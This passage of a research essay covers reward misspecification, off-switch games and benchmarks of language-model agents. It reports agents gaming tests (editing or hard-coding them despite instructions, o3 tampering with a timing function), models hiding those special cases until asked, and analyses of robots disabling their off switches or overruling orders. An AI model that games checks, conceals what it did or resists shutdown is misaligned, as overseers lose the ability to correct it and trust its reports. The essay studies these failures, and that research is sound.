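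Milli and Dragan prove that one mistake is never better than the other. A robot that expects teaching from a literal person does no better, and often worse, than a robot that expects no teaching from a pedagogic one. The proof takes three steps:

1. Taking people literally is by definition the best response to a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching from that person can't do better.
2. A pedagogic person is by definition at least as helpful as a literal one to a robot that takes people literally.
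3. So the robot that takes a pedagogic person literally does at least as well as the one that takes a literal person literally, which in turn does at least as well as the one that expects teaching from a literal person.

They also used demonstrations by 60 people recruited online, some of whom knew that a learner would watch them. The robot that took people literally did slightly better even with those who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those trying to teach. In simulations, this variation reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%. That was not enough to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

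Giving the robot a mixture of the two models didn't help either, even though the mixture predicted people's behaviour far better. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, restated here in terms of designers. Three designers want A, and two of them write text 1 while the other writes text 2. Six want B, and two of them write text 2 while four write text 3. An agent that knows these frequencies, and considers A and B equally likely beforehand, will be undecided when it reads text 2. Another agent starts from the same odds but wrongly believes that designers who want B write text 2 two-thirds of the time. It will be 67% sure of B, which is right, since two of the three designers who wrote text 2 wanted B.

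This result counts less against accurate models than it seems to, because the first agent's mistake is in its starting beliefs, which don't reflect that twice as many designers want B as want A. With correct starting beliefs, it would also reach 67%. The second agent does well only because its two errors cancel out. In practice, though, an agent rarely knows how common each intention is, so a more accurate model of how people write won't necessarily lead it to better conclusions about what they want.

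Mathematical results on inferring rewards from behaviour, rather than text, are mixed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an agent using a crude model of noisy choice can still identify the best behaviour if people take the best actions more often than the others, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. A model of perfect choice tolerates no error. But neither model can guarantee the right answer if the agent is wrong about how its environment works or how much the person discounts the future.

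In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can allow a very large error in the inferred reward. Designers can add terms to a reward that cancel out over time at one discount factor, and so don't affect behaviour, but that don't quite cancel at any other. If such a term is worth 10,000 in some state and the two factors are 0.99 and 0.98, a difference of 100 points remains every time the agent enters that state. A learner that assumes the wrong factor can't rule out rewards with such terms by watching behaviour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

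This is relevant to P25 because someone who ranks states without thinking about what follows makes a large error about discounting, treating the future as if it hardly counted.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct tiny errors in the model of a person that cause huge errors in the inferred reward, but these errors have to target exactly the actions the agent observes. Under an additional assumption, they prove that

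expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c is a constant that is larger when the person's choices pin down the reward more sharply. Any improvement in the model therefore lowers the limit on how wrong the agent can be. Their assumption roughly means that if raising the value of an option makes somebody prefer it, raising it further can't reverse the preference. It held for many of the biases they tried, though they give a simple counterexample.

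Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is hard to interpret and that the measure of error can mislead. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action, for example, are almost equal but can lead to opposite behaviour. This seems a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't show that better models are useless.

A crude model can also do harm. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness. An agent that treated a biased person as noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. An agent that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed noise. With a correct model of the bias, an agent could even learn more from biased people than from rational ones. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same whether or not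 she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side.

These findings are compatible. A detailed model is risky when people vary in ways it leaves out, as people did when they tried to teach. It is more promising when most people make the same kind of error, as most of the Hungry Thirsty participants did by ranking states. But Chan and colleagues studied only simulated people, and nobody has tested whether a model of state ranking would improve inference from real designers' rewards. Booth and colleagues propose work of this kind, building on inverse reward design.

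### Evidence that could improve the models

To measure designers' mistakes, researchers need to know what the designers wanted, and they usually don't. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because inferring real people's rewards would have meant relying on the very assumptions they were testing. In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by telling participants the aim. Similar experiments with longer lists of features, and without a prompt for each one, could measure how often people forget a feature.

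A designer's earlier drafts would help too. If she changed a number after a training run and the change fixed a visible fault, she probably chose the new number for its effect on behaviour. A number she never changed from her first draft is more likely to come from a ranking. Most models of people can't use this evidence because they assume a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the person learn over time, which suits designers who try about four rewards in an hour.

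Researchers should then judge an error model by how well it recovers designers' intentions from new rewards in tasks it wasn't fitted to, not just by how well it predicts what designers write.

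## When an agent should proceed, hold back, ask or defer

An agent that doubts its objective still has to do something, and both caution and questions have a cost. Suppose the robot in the yard reaches a short cut across lava. In invented units, crossing gains 1 if the lava is harmless and loses 10 if it is harmful. The detour is worth 0. The robot can also ask the designer, who always answers correctly, but the question costs 0.2 in time and attention. If the probability of harm is p, the options are worth:

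- crossing: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p
- the detour: 0
- asking, then crossing only if the lava is harmless: (1 − p) × 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 − p

| Probability of harm | Crossing | Detour | Asking | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.79 | Cross |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Ask |
| 0.9 | −8.9 | 0 | −0.1 | Detour |

Asking is best when p is between 0.02 and 0.8. The range is this wide because a wrong crossing loses ten times what the short cut gains.

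The more asking subtracts from the payoff, the narrower the range of p in which it is the best choice. If it subtracts 0.5, asking is best only when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, and if it subtracts more than about 0.91, asking is never best. Unreliable answers also narrow the range. If the designer is wrong 10% of the time and asking subtracts 0.2, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 10p − 0.2, or 0.7 − 1.9p, which makes it best only when p is between about 0.03 and 0.37. A robot with p at 0.5 should then take the detour without asking. If the designer is wrong more than 39% of the time, asking is never best, even when it subtracts only 0.2.

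A proxy written for a yard without lava gives the robot no evidence about lava, so a robot that starts with a 0.01 probability that lava is harmful will keep that estimate and cross without asking.

A robot that plans for the worst case wouldn't ask either. The worst answer it could get is that the lava is harmful, and it would then take the detour and end up 0.2 worse off than if it had done so without asking. It would have a reason to ask only if it also gave some weight to the possibility that the lava is harmless.

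### Choosing the question

The lava robot has one obvious question. The flight-buying program that Mindermann and colleagues describe has to choose among a huge number of them, because each question is a short list of reward functions from which Alice picks the best. In active inverse reward design, the program picks the list that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about her intention the most:

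information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | intention)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard the answer is to predict. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what she wanted. Suppose she has one of two equally likely intentions. If each would lead her to a different, definite answer, the question yields 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she would be indifferent under either intention and pick at random, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

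There are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from 100 candidates, so the program builds its list one function at a time, always adding the one that most increases the expected information. This takes about 500 evaluations. Mindermann and colleagues tested this method on simulated flight purchases and on a grid where the agent had to approach some objects and avoid others. The method worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists, and much better than asking about a random one. Its advantage over random questions grew over the 20 questions, probably because a random question rarely helps resolve the little uncertainty that remains.

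In another type of question, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets only one or a few. These questions worked best when the program chose the fixed weights carefully too.

The method chooses which question to ask but not whether to ask one, because it assigns no penalty to asking. It also measures how much the program learns about the reward, not how useful the answer is. Asking whether Alice prefers an aisle seat could yield a full bit of information even if every flight has aisle seats available, while asking about lava could yield only half a bit but save the robot. All the answers in the tests came from simulated designers, so the results don't show how well people would cope with 20 such lists.

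### The price of holding back

An agent that can't ask can still limit how far it trusts the proxy. Liu and colleagues train an agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy in the situations an existing policy visits. They prove a lower limit on how much the agent's new behaviour improves on that policy by the intended reward:

improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

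G is the gain in the proxy, D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old, and both rewards are in standard deviations. For a change with G = 1 and D = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.3, the lower bound is 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the change could make things worse and the cautious choice is to keep the old behaviour. The lower bound for this change is zero when r is about 0.71.

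A cautious agent also turns down changes that would have been improvements. Liu and colleagues worry that an agent guarding against too broad a set of rewards will guard against some that nobody could have intended, so they limit a second version to weighted sums of known features. This version did best under the worst reward built from those features, but it got worse when the researchers judged it on features that were missing during training, while the unrestricted version hardly changed. Restricting the set of rewards thus reduces needless caution but brings back the problem of omissions.

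Caution did not reduce performance much in the researchers' experiments, where the unrestricted agents stayed competitive on the intended reward. The researchers chose r by searching for the value with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment, so a designer with a new task has no obvious default.

### Why doubt gives a reason to accept correction

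A person who can switch a robot off is in much the same position as a designer who can answer its question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, propose the action and wait for the person to decide, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth U, which the person knows and the robot does not.

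If the person stops the robot exactly when U is negative, meaning the action would be bad, then waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). That is never less than the value of switching off, which is 0, or of acting, which is the average of U, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch. With the lava figures and p at 0.5, acting is worth −4.5, switching off 0 and waiting 0.5. Even when p is 0.01, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting 0.89.

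The argument fails if being switched off gives the robot no information about U. If lightning cut the power at random, for example, the robot would have reason to protect itself against it. A person who makes mistakes falls between this case and that of a person who is always right. If the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.9p, and the robot does better to go ahead once p is below about 0.011. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car can judge well enough what it should do and the toddler can't.

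For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, they derive

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where μ is the robot's estimate of U and σ² the variance of its beliefs. The number s is how steeply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, provided that the person's choices track what the action is worth.

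In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt gave them a stronger incentive to wait but made them less useful, especially if they had many actions to choose from. This suggests that designers should not make robots as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that resists being switched off and one too inefficient to be worth having.

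A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), has the robot estimate a person's preferences from what the person communicates. It proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The model assumes that both the person and the robot know the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

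### Errors that remove the reason

These results assume that the robot is unsure about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where it isn't. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot's reward function values the risky action at 2 or 54.

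The faulty robot prefers the risky action in either case. It can't represent a person for whom the safe action is better, so it has to treat an order to take the safe action as a mistake. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, so the loss of 50 becomes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest possible gain. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot can dismiss an order to shut down for the same reason.

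Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now expect a payoff of at least 0.9, by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can reach its goal another way. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes sound robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

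An obvious reply is to make the robot doubt the sign as well. Suppose the faulty robot allows a 1% chance that its sign is wrong, and expects people to give a wrong order once in 200 times. By a rough calculation, an order to take the safe action then raises the chance that the sign is wrong and the risky action would be a disaster to 50%. The robot now estimates the risky action's value at about −11, so it obeys.

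That small doubt is enough only because somebody anticipated sign errors. Carey argues that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Carey would rather make shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that will work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

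### An agent that has learned all it can

Another objection is that a robot may eventually lose its reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to MIRI, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which directed it at Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. A robot accepts correction because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it can also learn this by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, a person reaching for the off switch gives it no new information, so it has no further reason to stop.

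A robot that anticipates this may resist earlier. Suppose the lava robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that lava is harmful, and its designer is wrong 10% of the time. Even if asking carries no penalty, leaving the decision to the designer has an expected value of −0.05. If the robot could instead disable its switch, study the designer at a penalty of 0.1, and learn for certain whether lava is harmful, the expected value would be 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

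The natural reply is that a robot has no need to defer once it has correctly learned what people want. *Human Control* (2023) proves a version of this. An agent that learns preferences will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to if it knows what the person values, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the person observes, and if the person never requests a shutdown needlessly. A practical reply is that people's wishes are complicated enough to keep an agent unsure for a long time.

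Critics can accept both replies and still object, because people want an off switch mainly in case the learning has gone wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask about colours, but no reason to ask whether anybody wants paperclips.

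A mild version of this turned up in the flight experiments. When Mindermann and colleagues had the program wrongly assume that the intended reward was a weighted sum of features, the answers made it confident, but its choices in new environments stayed poor. The objection therefore has the same source as Carey's, a model that excludes the truth. It seems sound as a warning against relying on uncertainty alone, since people most need to stop an agent when it is confident and wrong.

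### When to obey an order

The same trade-off arises with ordinary orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order at every step. One always obeys. The other infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and does what seems best, even if that means disobeying the latest order. If someone usually orders the safe route and once orders a dangerous one, the second robot can treat the odd order as a mistake.

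If a robot has a correct model of a person and infers what they want as well as possible, it provably never does worse on average than a robot that simply obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly from them.

The result changes if the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it should have been, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. Hadfield-Menell adds in his thesis that if a feature is missing, more orders don't correct this, and the robot may go on making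 mistakes indefinitely.

An order can reveal that a robot's model of what a person wants is missing a feature. Suppose the model counts only steps, and the robot can take a route of 7, 9 or 11 steps. The shortest or longest route is best, depending on whether the person prefers fewer or more steps. No weight on steps makes the 9-step route the single best choice, so an order to take it suggests that the person cares about something else, such as avoiding lava on the shortest route.

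Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys a first batch of orders unconditionally, ten in their simulation. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after inferring the person's wishes from that order alone. A robot whose model has the right features nearly always would. If the check fails too often, the robot treats its model as wrong and obeys every order from then on. In the simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were missing.

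The test can't catch every error. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees the person choose that label every time, so it passes the test. It then carries out the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore shutdown.

Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but recommend that robots err towards obedience for now. That seems right for the lava robot, whose main risk is a feature nobody listed. But obedience does not help when the designer orders the robot across lava she has not noticed.

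### Filling gaps from shared norms

People who work for others seldom ask about every gap in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts, which are almost never complete. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each reason has a counterpart in reward design, and conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

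Some gaps in a contract are deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or they may leave out something easy to measure because rewarding it would draw effort away from something harder to measure. For example, a school that cares about test scores might still pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem solving. Similarly, an agent shouldn't assume that a low weight in a reward function means the designer cares little about what it measures, because the designer may have chosen the weight for its effect on incentives.

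Incomplete contracts are workable because law and custom supply the missing terms. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that has appeared in its path. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase because she knows that breaking it would count against her, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a similar ability to consult norms outside their own reward.

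They don't propose building in a fixed list of norms, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery.

In the lava calculation, a norm would work as evidence. If people generally don't want their equipment driven into lava, the robot might raise its probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.95. The detour is then the best option, and the robot doesn't need to ask.

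An agent may present what suits its own objective as what the designer must have meant. Human contracts offer some protection against this, since a neutral third party settles disputes and a worker who guesses conveniently may have to pay damages. A robot that fills the gaps in its own instructions also judges whether it filled them correctly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict of interest exists as soon as an AI's reward differs from what people want.

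The lava figures suggest a partial safeguard that the paper doesn't propose. A robot that wrongly infers a prohibition loses 1, while one that wrongly infers a permission loses 10. A robot could therefore follow an inferred prohibition without asking, but ask before relying on an inferred permission. This can't be a general rule, because with the urgent medical boxes, wrongly inferring a prohibition is the worse mistake. In either case, the robot should report which gap in the document it filled and how, so that the designer learns the gap was there.

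Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might indicate how well its objective matches people's. A badly matched system loses more by handing over a decision, because people will more often choose an option that its objective ranks low. However, a strategic system could ask only about decisions where it has little to lose, so designers would have to look at what it asks about as well as how often it asks.

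### When the objective is fixed and the agent very capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that never asks. Its designer fixes in advance an objective that scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how its environment works and maximises the score. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that made random changes would get almost none of them accepted.

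The analysis calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that is itself no better than what an agent without any knowledge could achieve, for example by leaving the grid to its human managers. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must carry a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ K / p

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. K grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to score enough outcomes correctly that the highest-scoring possible outcome is also acceptable. If the scores carry too little information, the agent in effect skillfully pursues an arbitrary goal.

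How alarming this is depends on K. If the designer would accept a value of 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then K is about 4 bits. The objective then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The paper's totals are prohibitive because it assumes that specifying even one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of them.

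The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's wishes are surely more regular than that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The result is best read as a warning about objectives that leave a capable agent with a vast number of unfamiliar options.

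One remedy is to limit how far the agent optimises. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, any amount of information about the designer's wishes, however small, is enough for some proxy, optimised to some degree, to beat the best an uninformed agent could do. Developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping the agent close to an existing policy, as Liu and colleagues do. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree.

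The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. The designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn more from its surroundings. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reaches a similar position by showing that, under general conditions, optimising a fixed objective that omits things people care about can cause arbitrarily large losses. It gives two solutions in theory, which are to keep revising the agent's incentives or to limit its impact. The 2026 paper leaves open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe, and it doesn't account for the burden on the designer of providing answers.

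## How language-model agents read written objectives

The designer of the lava robot had to list lava before the robot could avoid it, but a language model has already learned about lava in training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed several models in small grid worlds drawn with letters and symbols, without telling them the goal or what the symbols meant. In one run, GPT-5-mini correctly inferred that the tiles marked L were lava, went around them and reached the goal. In another, it wrongly inferred that it was level with the gap in the lava and walked into a lava tile.

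An agent that knows about lava must still recognise what its designer meant, notice where the written objective fails to express it, and act on that understanding. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models are often good at the first but much less reliable at the other two.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers often give a coding agent two written objectives, a description of what the program should do and a set of tests it should pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the two contradict each other. They had a language model alter the tests for 103 programming problems and 349 bugs from real software. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. The researchers told the agents not to modify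 the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one, so any agent that passed had cheated.

On the real bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected result. GPT-5 cheated far less on the programming problems, passing 2.9% of the one-off versions.

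The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated on the conflicting programming problems. With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of them. The rate fell to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping its code to fit one. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording added no facts about the problems, so GPT-5 must have been able to tell without help that the tests were wrong, but it didn't act on this until it was told to.

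The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible. Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the request to pass all the tests, so the incompatible requests alone don't explain the cheating.

Letting the agents end a task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bugs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in every model, but made them worse at ordinary tasks.

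Agents also behave this way outside tasks that researchers have made impossible. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 tampered with a timing function to fool a scoring program. In later METR tests described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

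### Recognition after the fact

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the impossible programming problems to three newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Sonnet cheated only on the one-off versions, at a rate of 43%. The models cheated only by adding a special case for the altered test, which can't satisfy two tests that contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues had found that more capable models generally cheated more, but here Sonnet, the middle model in capability, cheated the most.

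After each task, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed and why. The models cheated 55 times across all the runs, and each time the model disclosed the special case in its final report. One wrote that its program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". But before Ghosh asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheats.

This is strong evidence that the models knew what they had done, but weaker evidence that they knew while working that the user would object. Honest answers also help only a user who thinks to ask, and training can make models less forthcoming, as it did in the Google run where unmentioned hacks became more common.

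*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every recent coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest tasks. But in ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on easier tasks. One possible reason is that ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheats, and a model may need to understand a program fairly well before it can fake a solution.

### Guessing a goal nobody stated

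In the grid worlds, by contrast, the models had to guess what the designers wanted. Some of the worlds have a visible reward and a separate hidden score for the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models over 100 episodes in each world. In a version of the tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of only 3.4.

Another test was a small boat race in which the agent was supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two tiles, noted in its reasoning that it was doing so, and carried on. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the model earned only about 9 of a possible 50 points of visible reward, so it may have been playing badly. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, but Qwen3-235B-Instruct did not. An explicit instruction to complete laps raised the Instruct model's hidden score from −9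 to 22, still far below the Thinking model's 48.

A model can score well without understanding. One world tests whether an agent will accept being switched off. The Thinking model scored almost perfectly there because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The models' visible scores rose, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before they discovered the safe one. Because the prompts left out the goal, most of these results concern how well models can infer an intention, and provide little evidence about whether they follow one they know.

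### Noticing that something is missing

A user who forgets a requirement may still get the right program if the agent asks about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask. It took 500 well-described bugs and used a language model to remove much of the detail from the descriptions. Agents received either the full or the shortened description and were allowed to ask questions. Another model played the user and could answer from the full description. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a shortened description, and how often they asked needlessly about a full one.

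| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 tell the two versions apart, but it made Llama ask about almost everything and had no effect on Qwen, which never asked. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns. Their shortened descriptions were also vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

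When the researchers made questions compulsory, every model fixed more bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89% as often as it did with full descriptions, while Llama succeeded 54% as often. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions that the code couldn't answer. Qwen asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code.

Many gaps become visible only after work begins. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five such gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. About 42% were omissions, 36% ambiguities and 22% inconsistencies. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but that person answered only questions about the gaps.

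| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These are the shares of tasks that a model solved within three attempts. They understate how well the models ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts.

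Claude's 61% also depended on being able to explore the database. When it could only read the task description, it resolved 11%. The drop was smallest for inconsistencies, since conflicting statements often appeared in the description itself. Similarly, in human projects, readers mostly find wrong statements, while people discover omissions during use.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed a gap and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude more often noticed a gap but did nothing about it. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

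### Whether the answers help

The best evidence on recent models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An agent received the client's incomplete request, questioned a simulated client until it chose to stop, and then built the software without further help.

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Complete requirements from the start |
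| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed about 62% of the gap for Luna and about half of it for GLM. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking. The researchers had told the agents to ask about critical details, so the results don't show how often agents would ask without being told to. The 5% and 6% are low partly because software can pass only if it accepts inputs and returns outputs in the form the tests require, which an agent may have no way of guessing.

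Questions at the start can't uncover every requirement. In the real conversations behind these tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. Agents also misunderstood some answers, and later misdescribed between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the simulated client had fully explained.

Without such firm instructions, agents still rarely ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already stated. The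 simulated users also gave answers that conflicted with the task 9% of the time.

Having a model write several programs from the same description and comparing their behavior can reveal ambiguities without relying on the model to detect its own uncertainty. Kamsties and colleagues similarly advise comparing several people's interpretations. *CONTRA* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind produces many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary ones.

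Developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about recognising gaps.

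That reward is itself a written objective, and its numbers are debatable. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of identifying a gap, whereas the threshold in the lava calculation depended on how much a wrong guess would lose. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring how different kinds of missing information affect success and basing the training objective on the results.

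### When the instructions are wrong about the world

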